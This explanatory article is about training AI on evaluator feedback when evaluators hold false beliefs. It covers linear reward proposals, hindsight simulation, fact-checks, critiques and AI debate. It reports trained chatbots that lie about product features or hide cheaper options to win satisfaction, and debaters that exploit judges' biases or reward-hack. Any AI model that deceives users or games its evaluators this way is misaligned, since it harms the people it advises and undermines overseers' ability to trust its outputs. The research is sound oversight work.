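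A more flexible substitute covers more evaluators but can leave more ambiguity. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the top row from the bottom. A substitute that treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button separately covers this evaluator. But a developer could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its upside-down mirror image without changing any rating, because the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. Requiring mirror images to have the same reward removes the ambiguity if the developer knows that only presses can earn a reward. The restricted substitute still covers the evaluator, who doesn't care which way up the scene is.

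For practical use, Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from AI models. They haven't tested the proposal, which has four steps:

1. Take a capable AI model and use the numbers inside it, not its answers, to describe each full trajectory.
2. Make a version that imitates the evaluator's understanding, and use the numbers inside that version to describe what the evaluator saw.
3. Find weights on the imitation's internal numbers that predict the evaluator's ratings.
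4. Apply the same weights to the capable model's internal numbers, and train the AI system on the resulting scores.

The earlier example of the evaluator who reviews code shows how this could work. Blocks 4 and 5 both contain valid code with a vulnerability, but the evaluator missed the vulnerability in block 4. Suppose each model has just two internal numbers. The first is validity plus vulnerability, and the second is validity alone:

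| Block | Imitation's numbers | Evaluator's rating | Capable model's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, vulnerability missed | 1, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| 5, vulnerability noticed | 2, 1 | −2 | 2, 1 |

The weights that reproduce both ratings are −5 and 8. Without having to work out what each number represents, the developer can apply these weights to the capable model's numbers. Block 4 then scores 2 × (−5) + 1 × 8 = −2, which is the rating the evaluator would have given after noticing the vulnerability.

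This works because a single linear translation turns either model's numbers into the evaluator's features. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the real vulnerability in the capable model and the believed vulnerability in the imitation. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of translation is enough for covering (Theorem 3.5). They think such a translation may exist because earlier research found that AI models represent many human concepts linearly.

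Evaluators who only choose between responses provide less information. The ratings of 3 and −2 determine both weights, but a choice between the two blocks shows only that block 4 seems better by 5. That difference sets the first weight at −5 but does not determine the second, because changing the second weight from 8 to 12 raises both predicted ratings by 4 and leaves the predicted choices the same.

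But the change doesn't raise every score by 4. Suppose another program, with numbers 3 and 2, has twice as much valid code and one vulnerability. With the correct weights it scores 1, below the 3 for a safe version of block 4. With the wrong second weight it scores 9, above the safe block's 7. An unknown constant in the ratings has therefore caused a real error in the values. Lang and Forré can rule this out in general only if feature strengths always add up to the same total, which AI models' internal numbers usually don't. They leave the question of how much this matters to experiments. In this example, comparing programs with different amounts of valid code would determine the second weight.

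### Whether the imitation shares people's mistakes

Lang and Forré call the second step the most speculative part of their proposal. The imitation's internal numbers must leave out what the evaluator misses. If they represented the vulnerability in both blocks, the two blocks would have identical numbers but ratings of 3 and −2. The best fit would predict 0.5 for both, the same error that standard training produces.

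The easiest case is one where the evaluator lacks information that skill could not supply. The developer can then use the capable model for both roles and, while fitting the weights, show it only what the evaluator saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns from the evaluator's log instead of the full record. Even here, the model's predictions have to match how suspicious the evaluator was. Two evaluators can read the same silent log, and one may be 90% sure that it conceals a failure while the other is only 10% sure.

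For cases where evaluators misunderstand what they see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tuning it to the same effect. Either could change the model's answers without changing what it represents internally. They cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers could sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's internal numbers even when the model's answer was false. If a prompted model works like this, it will give the evaluator's mistaken verdict while still representing the flaw the evaluator missed.

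They also cite a 2024 experiment that points the other way. Researchers trained a model to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, and its internal representations helped predict the brain activity of people doing the same task. This suggests that training on human behaviour can make a model's internal workings more like people's. But resembling brain activity in general is much easier than missing the same flaw that a person would miss in a particular piece of code.

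Another option is an earlier version of the capable model, saved partway through training. It would be less capable, but its mistakes might differ from people's. It could miss a bug that any programmer would notice and catch one that most would overlook. Further training may also change which internal numbers represent a vulnerability, and weights fitted to the early version would then mean something different in the final one.

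The capable model has to represent the features that evaluators get wrong. To illustrate how demanding this is, Lang and Forré wrote that only a vastly superhuman model could determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is true. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But finding a proof through a long search is different from representing the answer in a form that a linear reward can read as soon as the model sees the question. A developer might have to wait until the capable model has finished working on a problem before applying the weights.

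Researchers can test parts of the proposal separately. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the remaining ambiguity and compare the learned values with the true ones. For real evaluators, they suggest using sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal numbers into features people can interpret. Researchers could train one on the capable model and then apply it to the imitation. If the feature for a vulnerability is as strong in code where people missed the flaw as in code where they noticed it, the imitation reproduces people's answers without representing their beliefs.

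## Showing evaluators simulated consequences before they compare

Instead of working out what evaluators believe about the future, a developer can show them a simulated future and ask them to judge that. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It has four steps:

1. A simulated user, played by a language model, talks to the assistant and then makes a decision, such as which TV to buy.
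2. A world model, meaning an AI model that predicts the results of actions, simulates what happens next.
3. An evaluator looks at the conversation and its result, and compares them with another conversation and its result.
4. The developer trains the assistant on the evaluator's choices, using ordinary RLHF or DPO.

For the two leaflets, evaluators would see how the town voted after each one in the simulation. They would then choose between certain approval and certain rejection, so their choices would separate supporters from opponents regardless of what they had expected beforehand. The simulator's predictions would replace the evaluators' beliefs, so the developer would no longer have to estimate those beliefs. But any errors in the predictions would enter the data in place of the evaluators' own.

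### Foresight value and hindsight value

After talking to the assistant, a person has beliefs about how things will turn out. Their foresight value is the average utility calculated from those beliefs. The hindsight value is the same average calculated from the world model's probabilities. Both account for how the conversation affects what the person does next.

Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution. A suitable TV is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The assistant falsely says that a cheap TV has 8K resolution, and the customer becomes 90% sure of this and buys it. The world model, which hasn't read the conversation, thinks the chance is only 20%:

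foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

hindsight value = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

If an honest answer would have led the customer to buy nothing, its value is 0 in both foresight and hindsight. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie, while training on hindsight rewards the honest answer.

This only works if the simulator isn't given the assistant's claims. A language model that reads "this TV has 8K resolution" may treat it as a fact and simulate a delighted customer. If the claim raised the simulator's estimate from 20% to 90%, the hindsight value would also be 0.8 and the lie would be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant's claims can then change which TV the customer buys, but not the simulator's estimate of what that TV can do.

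### How much of the future the evaluator needs to see

The theorem in the paper's appendix is about the length of the simulation. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of what happens after the conversation, and the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. The steps after that are missing, but each counts for less than the one before because of the discount factor γ. Together, they can change the difference in value between two futures by at most:

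γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With enough steps, an evaluator who follows the logistic formula will choose almost exactly as they would after seeing the whole future.

The theorem assumes that the steps shown are the ones that would really happen, so it has no term for the simulator's mistakes. It also doesn't describe the problem that hindsight is supposed to solve, which is that the assistant can mislead evaluators about the future. Liang and colleagues treat standard RLHF as the case where N is 0, but in this formula that means the evaluator ignores the future. The argument for hiding the assistant's claims therefore rests on the definitions of foresight and hindsight value and on the experiments.

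### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants or online courses. Each task offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could read all the features, but the user had to ask about them. The user had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

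For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, of which they used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The assistants were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the evaluator and usually also simulated the results. The researchers measured the user's true utility as follows:

- 0 if the user chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option didn't meet the requirement
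- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

If the only TVs with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0.77.

Under standard RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

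| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Because buying nothing is worth 0, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. The simulated evaluator must usually have believed the chatbot, because the rating instructions reserved the top score for accurate information and gave "misleading or incorrect information" as a reason for the lowest. The customers' satisfaction therefore probably came from that belief rather than from enjoying being misled.

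Standard RLHF also increased satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, whereas hindsight training improved utility. But a utility of 0.18 is still poor when a good purchase is worth up to 1.

One reason may be that most of the experiments used what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, in which evaluators see only part of the outcome. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably a cheap one. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only a $950 model was suitable, although it knew of another for $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks. An evaluator who learns only about the purchased item has no reason to complain. As in Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant can gain by hiding what the evaluator won't see, but here the evaluator is missing information about the outcome.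 Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything.

### The human study

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. There were ten shopping scenarios, each with ten people per version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately, then again after buyers had learned whether their item met the requirement. Finally, buyers could keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret:

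| | Standard RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots, or slightly preferred the worse one. Immediate ratings were uncorrelated with utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but correlated with it for the honest chatbot (p = 0.0005), whose users could tell from the conversation how well they were doing.

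The differences in later ratings, utility and regret are large, but the study provides less evidence than you would expect from 200 participants. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same question read the same reply. There were only ten scenarios, and nobody was spending their own money. A language model made all the training comparisons, so the study tests what people think of the trained chatbots, not whether human evaluators would give good training data after seeing simulated results.

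To check that model, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two chatbots in each of ten further scenarios. The model agreed with the majority every time, and 95% of its purchasing decisions matched people's. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that matched the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

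### Effects beyond shopping

Training on the shopping task also affected how truthful the models were on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests how well models detect made-up information in answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after standard RLHF but was 58% after hindsight training. On similar tests in TrustLLM, its average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after standard RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. Hindsight training also led to better results than standard RLHF on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

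The HaluEval results mostly show that hindsight training avoided damage, while the TrustLLM results suggest that it may have made the model more truthful. Sycophancy hardly changed. The model altered its answers to suit users' stated preferences 68.5% of the time before training, 70.0% after standard RLHF and 66.7% after hindsight training. Teaching a model not to lie about TVs would probably not fix sycophancy, which also depends on people liking agreement.

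### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even if the world model is inaccurate, the assistant has no incentive to distort the forecast, because its output can't affect the model's errors. This is true of the forecast for any particular purchase. But the assistant can affect which purchase the customer makes, so training can reward it for steering people towards purchases that the world model overrates.

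Suppose a simulator thinks laptop X will suit a customer 90% of the time and laptop Y 70% of the time, but X will actually suit them only 40% of the time. With the same utilities as for the TV, the values are:

| | Value according to the simulator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer buys X | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Customer buys Y | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If an honest description would lead the customer to buy Y, a false claim about X doubles the hindsight value and leaves the customer 0.6 worse off. The simulator wasn't given the false claim, but its error caused the claim to be rewarded. The inequality from Li and colleagues also applies with the simulator's value in place of the evaluator's, so the customer's loss can't be larger than the difference between the simulator's errors for the two purchases, which is 1.

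In the shopping experiment, using the smaller model as the simulator lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, even though it predicted results less accurately. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved simple facts from a product list, such as whether a TV has 8K resolution. A simulator that always overrated the same medicine or investment would give every evaluator the same false belief. If a simulator based its forecast for the leaflets on the same bad article that misled the supporter, showing evaluators the simulated vote would only make them more confident in the article's false claim.

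Keeping the simulator independent is also harder outside shopping. It has to read the leaflets to predict how the town will vote, because they change people's minds. Training could then favour a leaflet that the simulator wrongly predicts will persuade voters. A developer could at least hide any comments the assistant makes about its leaflet. With personal advice, the conversation may be the only source of information about the user's life. A developer could show the simulator only the user's messages, but by the end of a long conversation those may repeat what the assistant has said.

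Developers could make a simulator more accurate by training it on real results, but some ways of doing this can distort its probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that predicted what would happen when a robot pushed a cube. At first, its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained it on truthful comparisons showing which of two predictions was closer to what had happened. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that didn't occur in any of the 80 variations they had simulated for each push.

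For example, suppose a parcel takes either one day or nine days to arrive, equally often. A prediction of five days is closer than nine when the parcel arrives early, and closer than one when it arrives late, so it wins half its comparisons with each. The predictions of one and nine days also split their comparisons evenly. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three a probability of one third, although the parcel never takes five days. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem with a formula that accounted for how the judge decided which prediction was closer. With the same comparisons, the formula put at most 1.4 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred.

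### Rare disasters

Even a perfect simulator can mislead evaluators if they see only one simulated result for each response. Suppose some financial advice gains the user 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the other 1%, while more cautious advice always gives 0. The risky advice is worth −1.01 on average, so an evaluator who knew the odds would choose it about 27% of the time. But in 99 comparisons out of 100, the evaluator sees a gain of 1 next to a 0, and chooses the risky advice 73% of the time. Overall, evaluators choose the risky advice in 72% of comparisons.

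*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes how training on comparisons tends to give too little weight to very good and very bad outcomes when the reward model lacks information that affects people's choices. With simulated consequences, the missing information could be which result the simulator drew. The shopping tasks don't have this problem because a TV either has the feature or doesn't. For risky advice, developers could show evaluators the odds of each result, or ask them to rate individual results on a numerical scale and average the ratings.

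### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

The method also depends on predicting what users will do after the conversation, and language models are often too cooperative when they simulate users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The simulator received the real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message.

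The simulator was accurate for people who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be considering the offer. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less enthusiastic overall, but it didn't fix the difference between buyers and non-buyers, and it made the simulated buyers too reluctant.

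After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An assistant trained on these simulations could learn to pressure people who would actually have left. Liang and colleagues couldn't have detected this gap in their comparison with human decisions, because they told their participants what to shop for. As Chen points out, people who are given a goal in a study don't have to decide whether they want the thing.

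Simulated users also have to stay misled until the result arrives, and they may not. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students with a particular misconception dropped it after receiving feedback, even feedback about a different mistake. A simulated customer might similarly see through a false claim that a real customer would believe, and the assistant would then be penalized too little for making it.

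Simulated users can differ greatly from real ones, as research on medical advice shows. In the randomised trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated users, the models did better than they had with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Developers can reduce such errors by checking simulations against real behaviour. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that replays a conversation with a simulated user, compares the simulation with what the person did, and uses the differences to improve the description of that person.

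### Consequences that are distant or hard to show

Some effects appear only after years, and the theorem is a reason to run longer simulations. But *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are unreliable at simulating long sequences of computer tasks, where errors can build up. If each step had a 5% chance of sending a simulation permanently off course, 60% of simulations would still be on course after 10 steps but only 8% after 50. Mei and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by giving the simulator relevant tutorials.

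A specialised model may do better than a language model where researchers understand the process well. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes a study that used an economic model of income, jobs, investments and taxes to simulate people following AI advice from age 22 to 89. The advice was mostly sound, but people who had never used AI for financial advice asked questions that led to lower recommended saving rates, which left them with almost $100,000 less at age 60 than experienced users. An evaluator comparing two replies with slightly different saving rates would be unlikely to foresee this, but a simulated bank balance makes it obvious. The economic model was separate from the chatbots, so it didn't automatically share their mistakes.

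Other effects fall on people who aren't part of the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made participants less willing to repair a relationship, and that affects the other person too. If the simulation shows only how the user feels a month later, evaluators will leave that person out. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that anyone who trains AI on long-term outcomes has to say whose welfare counts and over what period. Improving the simulator won't settle this, because it is a question of values.

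Simulating the other person is difficult too. In *Who's in Charge?*, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. A simulator given only the user's side of an argument may make the other person behave exactly as the user expects. If the user is wrong about that person, evaluators would then see a convincing story that supports the mistake.

Open-ended advice also lacks the clear measure of success that made the shopping experiments possible. A dishwasher either has adjustable racks or doesn't, but someone who asks whether to change careers may care about money, status and free time without knowing how much each matters to them. Simulated results could help them compare two possible lives, but they would still have to decide which they preferred. A vivid scene of a bad day at the new job might also influence them more than it should. Liang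 and colleagues acknowledge that people value the same result differently, and suggest tailoring the simulations to individual users.

### Waiting for real results

An alternative to simulation is to ask people again after they have acted on a model's answer, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends. This avoids simulator error, but it is slow, and the effect of a single answer can be hard to detect.

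*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, and around three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. But their well-being was no better than the control group's.

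This may mean that the advice did little good, or that general well-being is too broad a measure to pick up benefits such as a better sleep routine. Either way, general well-being would be a weak training signal. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two assistants. Companies with millions of users could manage that for comparisons of whole assistants, but not for every pair of replies.

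Luck is easier to remove in a simulation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business that researchers can return to an earlier day. Four attempts start from the same situation and face the same random events, so any difference in results comes from the decisions. Training is still difficult when success is rare. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, all four would fail 81% of the time, leaving no success to compare with the failures.

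Developers could also combine real and predicted results. When outcomes arrive late, *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) recommends training a small model on past outcomes and using its predictions as feedback. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) similarly uses a model that draws on records of real experiments to predict how much each proposed AI research experiment would help, because testing them all would be too expensive. For personal advice, follow-up studies could provide such records, though a model trained on them might be unreliable for advice unlike any that people had tried.

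Real results don't always correct false beliefs, either. Among the users in *Who's in Charge?* who had acted on false beliefs, some lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, but most still held those beliefs. If a developer asked these users months later whether the AI had helped, many would probably say yes. Follow-up studies should therefore record what happened to people as well as their satisfaction, and have evaluators who don't share the false beliefs judge the results.

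## Giving evaluators evidence, critiques and debates

Simulated consequences correct an evaluator's forecast, but many false beliefs concern things that someone could check today, such as whether a program has a security flaw. A developer can help evaluators with these before they compare two responses. Four kinds of help correct different beliefs:

| Help | What the evaluator receives | Belief it can correct | Measure of success |
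|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and fact-checks | Search results and quotations, sometimes with an AI's verdict | Whether a claim is true | Agreement with carefully checked labels |
| Critiques | An AI's account of the flaws in a response | What the response contains or leaves out | Flaws found, or correct judgments |
| Debate | Arguments from two AI models for opposite answers | Which answer is right | Correct judgments before and after |
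| Instructions about the system | Its known limits, or examples of what it does now | What the trained system will be able to do | Changed choices and, ideally, a better trained system |

Most experiments on giving evaluators evidence, critiques or debates use questions with known answers. Such questions are a good way to test whether evaluators' beliefs became more accurate, but they can't show whether evaluators' values stayed the same.

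### Sources and fact-checks

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right more often than a typical rater (87.7% versus 75.1%), but people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output.

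On those 280 sentences, raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They did better when the fact-checker's verdict, which they didn't see, was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 84–86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unassisted raters.

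Over-reliance means following bad advice on a question one would otherwise have answered correctly. It is especially harmful in preference data because showing every evaluator the same wrong verdict replaces scattered errors with shared ones, and collecting more labels won't correct shared errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance when people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. They also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

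Over-reliance sometimes does less harm. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers lost a few correct answers to bad recommendations but gained more from good ones. The form of the help also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Some received conventional AI explanations and others "evaluative" assistance, which usually means evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 28 percentage points higher with evaluative assistance.

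Assistance can also stop helping evaluators. By a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them with the hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

### Critiques

A critique points out flaws that the evaluator may have missed. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries.

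A critique should correct an evaluator's beliefs about consequences without changing their values. In Lang and Forré's code example, an evaluator who missed a vulnerability rated a block of code 3. A critique that reveals the vulnerability should lower the rating to −2, because this evaluator values a vulnerability at −5. If the critique also convinces the evaluator that security matters twice as much as they had thought, the rating falls to −7, and a developer would infer a value of −10 that came partly from the critic.

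Critics also make mistakes. Jain and colleagues describe research from 2024 on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques other models' output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The researchers also described a trade-off between finding more problems and inventing them. An invented flaw could give everyone who reads the critique the same false belief.

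### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models defend opposite answers while a person judges which answer is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early results on debate and reports that they depended on what the debaters knew. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judgments further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and found that debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden text.

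Carro and colleagues' own debaters had no hidden text, but they were more capable than the judges, who were members of the public. Each judge answered a question about a little-known scientific or technological development, read one debate and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the researchers deliberately included many judges with false beliefs about the topic. A judge who became completely unsure and guessed would be right half the time, so doubt alone could account for about half of the improvement. When a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%).

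Combining judges' votes helped more than group discussion. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debates, while discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debates.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps human evaluators will also help AI evaluators.

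In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs that people hold more strongly. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups improved by about seven points. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

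Other studies found no overall benefit from short debates. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions, mostly about law and medicine, and let them consult a language model that they knew was usually right. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. In Jain and colleagues' study, one-round debates didn't mislead raters when the fact-checker was wrong or help them when it was right, perhaps because the raters ignored the debates.

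### Instructions about the system

Evaluators can't learn from facts about a response whether the trained system will be able to produce such responses reliably. In a driving study, Dandekar and colleagues showed that beliefs about a system's abilities can shift evaluators' choices. They recommend telling evaluators about limits they couldn't guess, such as a car's inability to turn as sharply as most. They warn that people may need technical knowledge to use this information.

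Success is harder to measure here because there is no answer key for how cautious a choice should be. The most direct test would be to train one system on choices from informed evaluators and another on choices from uninformed ones, then compare their performance.

Instructions can also change how people express their values. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they thought it should follow. A developer may want to know what people think an AI should learn, but that isn't the same as what they would choose for themselves.

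### When help becomes persuasion

An assistant that can inform evaluators can also persuade them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric meant to exploit biases in human judgment, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would select for effective rhetoric in much the same way.

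Questions of value may have no correct answer to limit how far a model can persuade evaluators. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. This could favour the truth on a factual question if the models are well informed, but on a question such as whether a town should want a new road, it would favour the model's opinion over the residents'.

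The leaflet example shows why a developer can't tell these effects apart from the choice alone. The mistaken supporter chooses leaflet A 77% of the time. After talking to an assistant, the supporter chooses it only 23% of the time. The assistant could have caused this in at least three ways:

| What changed | Chooses certain approval over certain rejection | Believed chance of approval with A |
|---|---|---|
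| The belief: the supporter learned the leaflets' true effects | 88%, as before | 0.8 → 0.2 |
| The value: the supporter now opposes the road | 88% → 12% | 0.8, as before |
| Only the answer: the supporter is following the assistant's advice | 88%, as before | 0.8, as before |

Only the first is a corrected belief.

Even when people change their beliefs, they may change them for the worse. In 223 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a single adviser argued against the judge's first answer. Judges adopted the adviser's view in about 133 of these sessions, and in 71 of those their first answer had been right. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. An adviser that was usually right would mislead fewer judges, but their agreement would still show only that the adviser had been convincing.

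Better accuracy isn't conclusive either, because people can improve their scores by copying an assistant that is usually right. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the model was right on 75% of the questions. People were right about 55% of the time before consulting it and 71% afterward. They would have done better still by agreeing with the model every time, which requires no understanding.

A more demanding test is to ask people a related question that the assistant didn't discuss. Carro and colleagues had a separate group read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. This group was right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who answered the question debated. But that wasn't significantly better than guessing, so it is only weak evidence that people had learned something they could apply to other questions.

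### Comparing the safeguards

Independent sources reduce the influence of the assistant's own wording. Jain and colleagues made sure that quotations came word for word from web pages, so the AI couldn't make them up. But the AI still chose which quotations to show, and accurate quotations can be one-sided. Letting people search for themselves doesn't guarantee that they'll notice the AI's mistakes. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

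Opposed advocates protect better against one-sided evidence because each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges with mainstream views, a single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Liu and colleagues' results show that debate doesn't protect judges from a side that is simply better at rhetoric.

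Recording choices before and after the help shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Jain and colleagues cite research indicating that having to commit to an answer first may also make people less likely to follow bad advice. But a change over time can have other causes. Their raters' unassisted accuracy rose by 7.6 points between the first and last rounds, and a developer who had introduced fact-checks in between might have wrongly credited them with the improvement.

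Randomly assigning the help solves that problem, because practice affects both groups equally. It shows how much the help changed people's choices, but not whether it did so by changing their beliefs or their values. To find that out, the developer also has to ask both groups what they believe and which outcomes they prefer when the outcomes are certain. These safeguards work best together, because sources and opposing advocates improve the information evaluators see, and the developer can use recorded choices and random assignment to measure the effect of that information.

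This becomes more complicated once the assistant itself learns from evaluators' verdicts, because it then has the same incentive to win approval as any other system trained on approval. Carro and colleagues cite two recent experiments on training with debate. In one, debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, models became better at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

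### A few informed labels or many cheap ones

Reading sources and debates takes time, so a developer with a fixed budget can collect fewer informed choices than quick ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using language tasks with known answers. They priced a correct label at $1 and a less reliable label from a small AI model at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the less reliable labels, then on the correct ones.

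The best mix depended on the budget. With $65, buying only cheap labels was best and gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was about nine cheap labels for every good one, which gave 77%. With $4,097, buying only good labels was best and gave 87%. Cheap labels help at first because they move the model in roughly the right direction. After enough of them, each additional one improves the model little, and the money is better spent on good labels.

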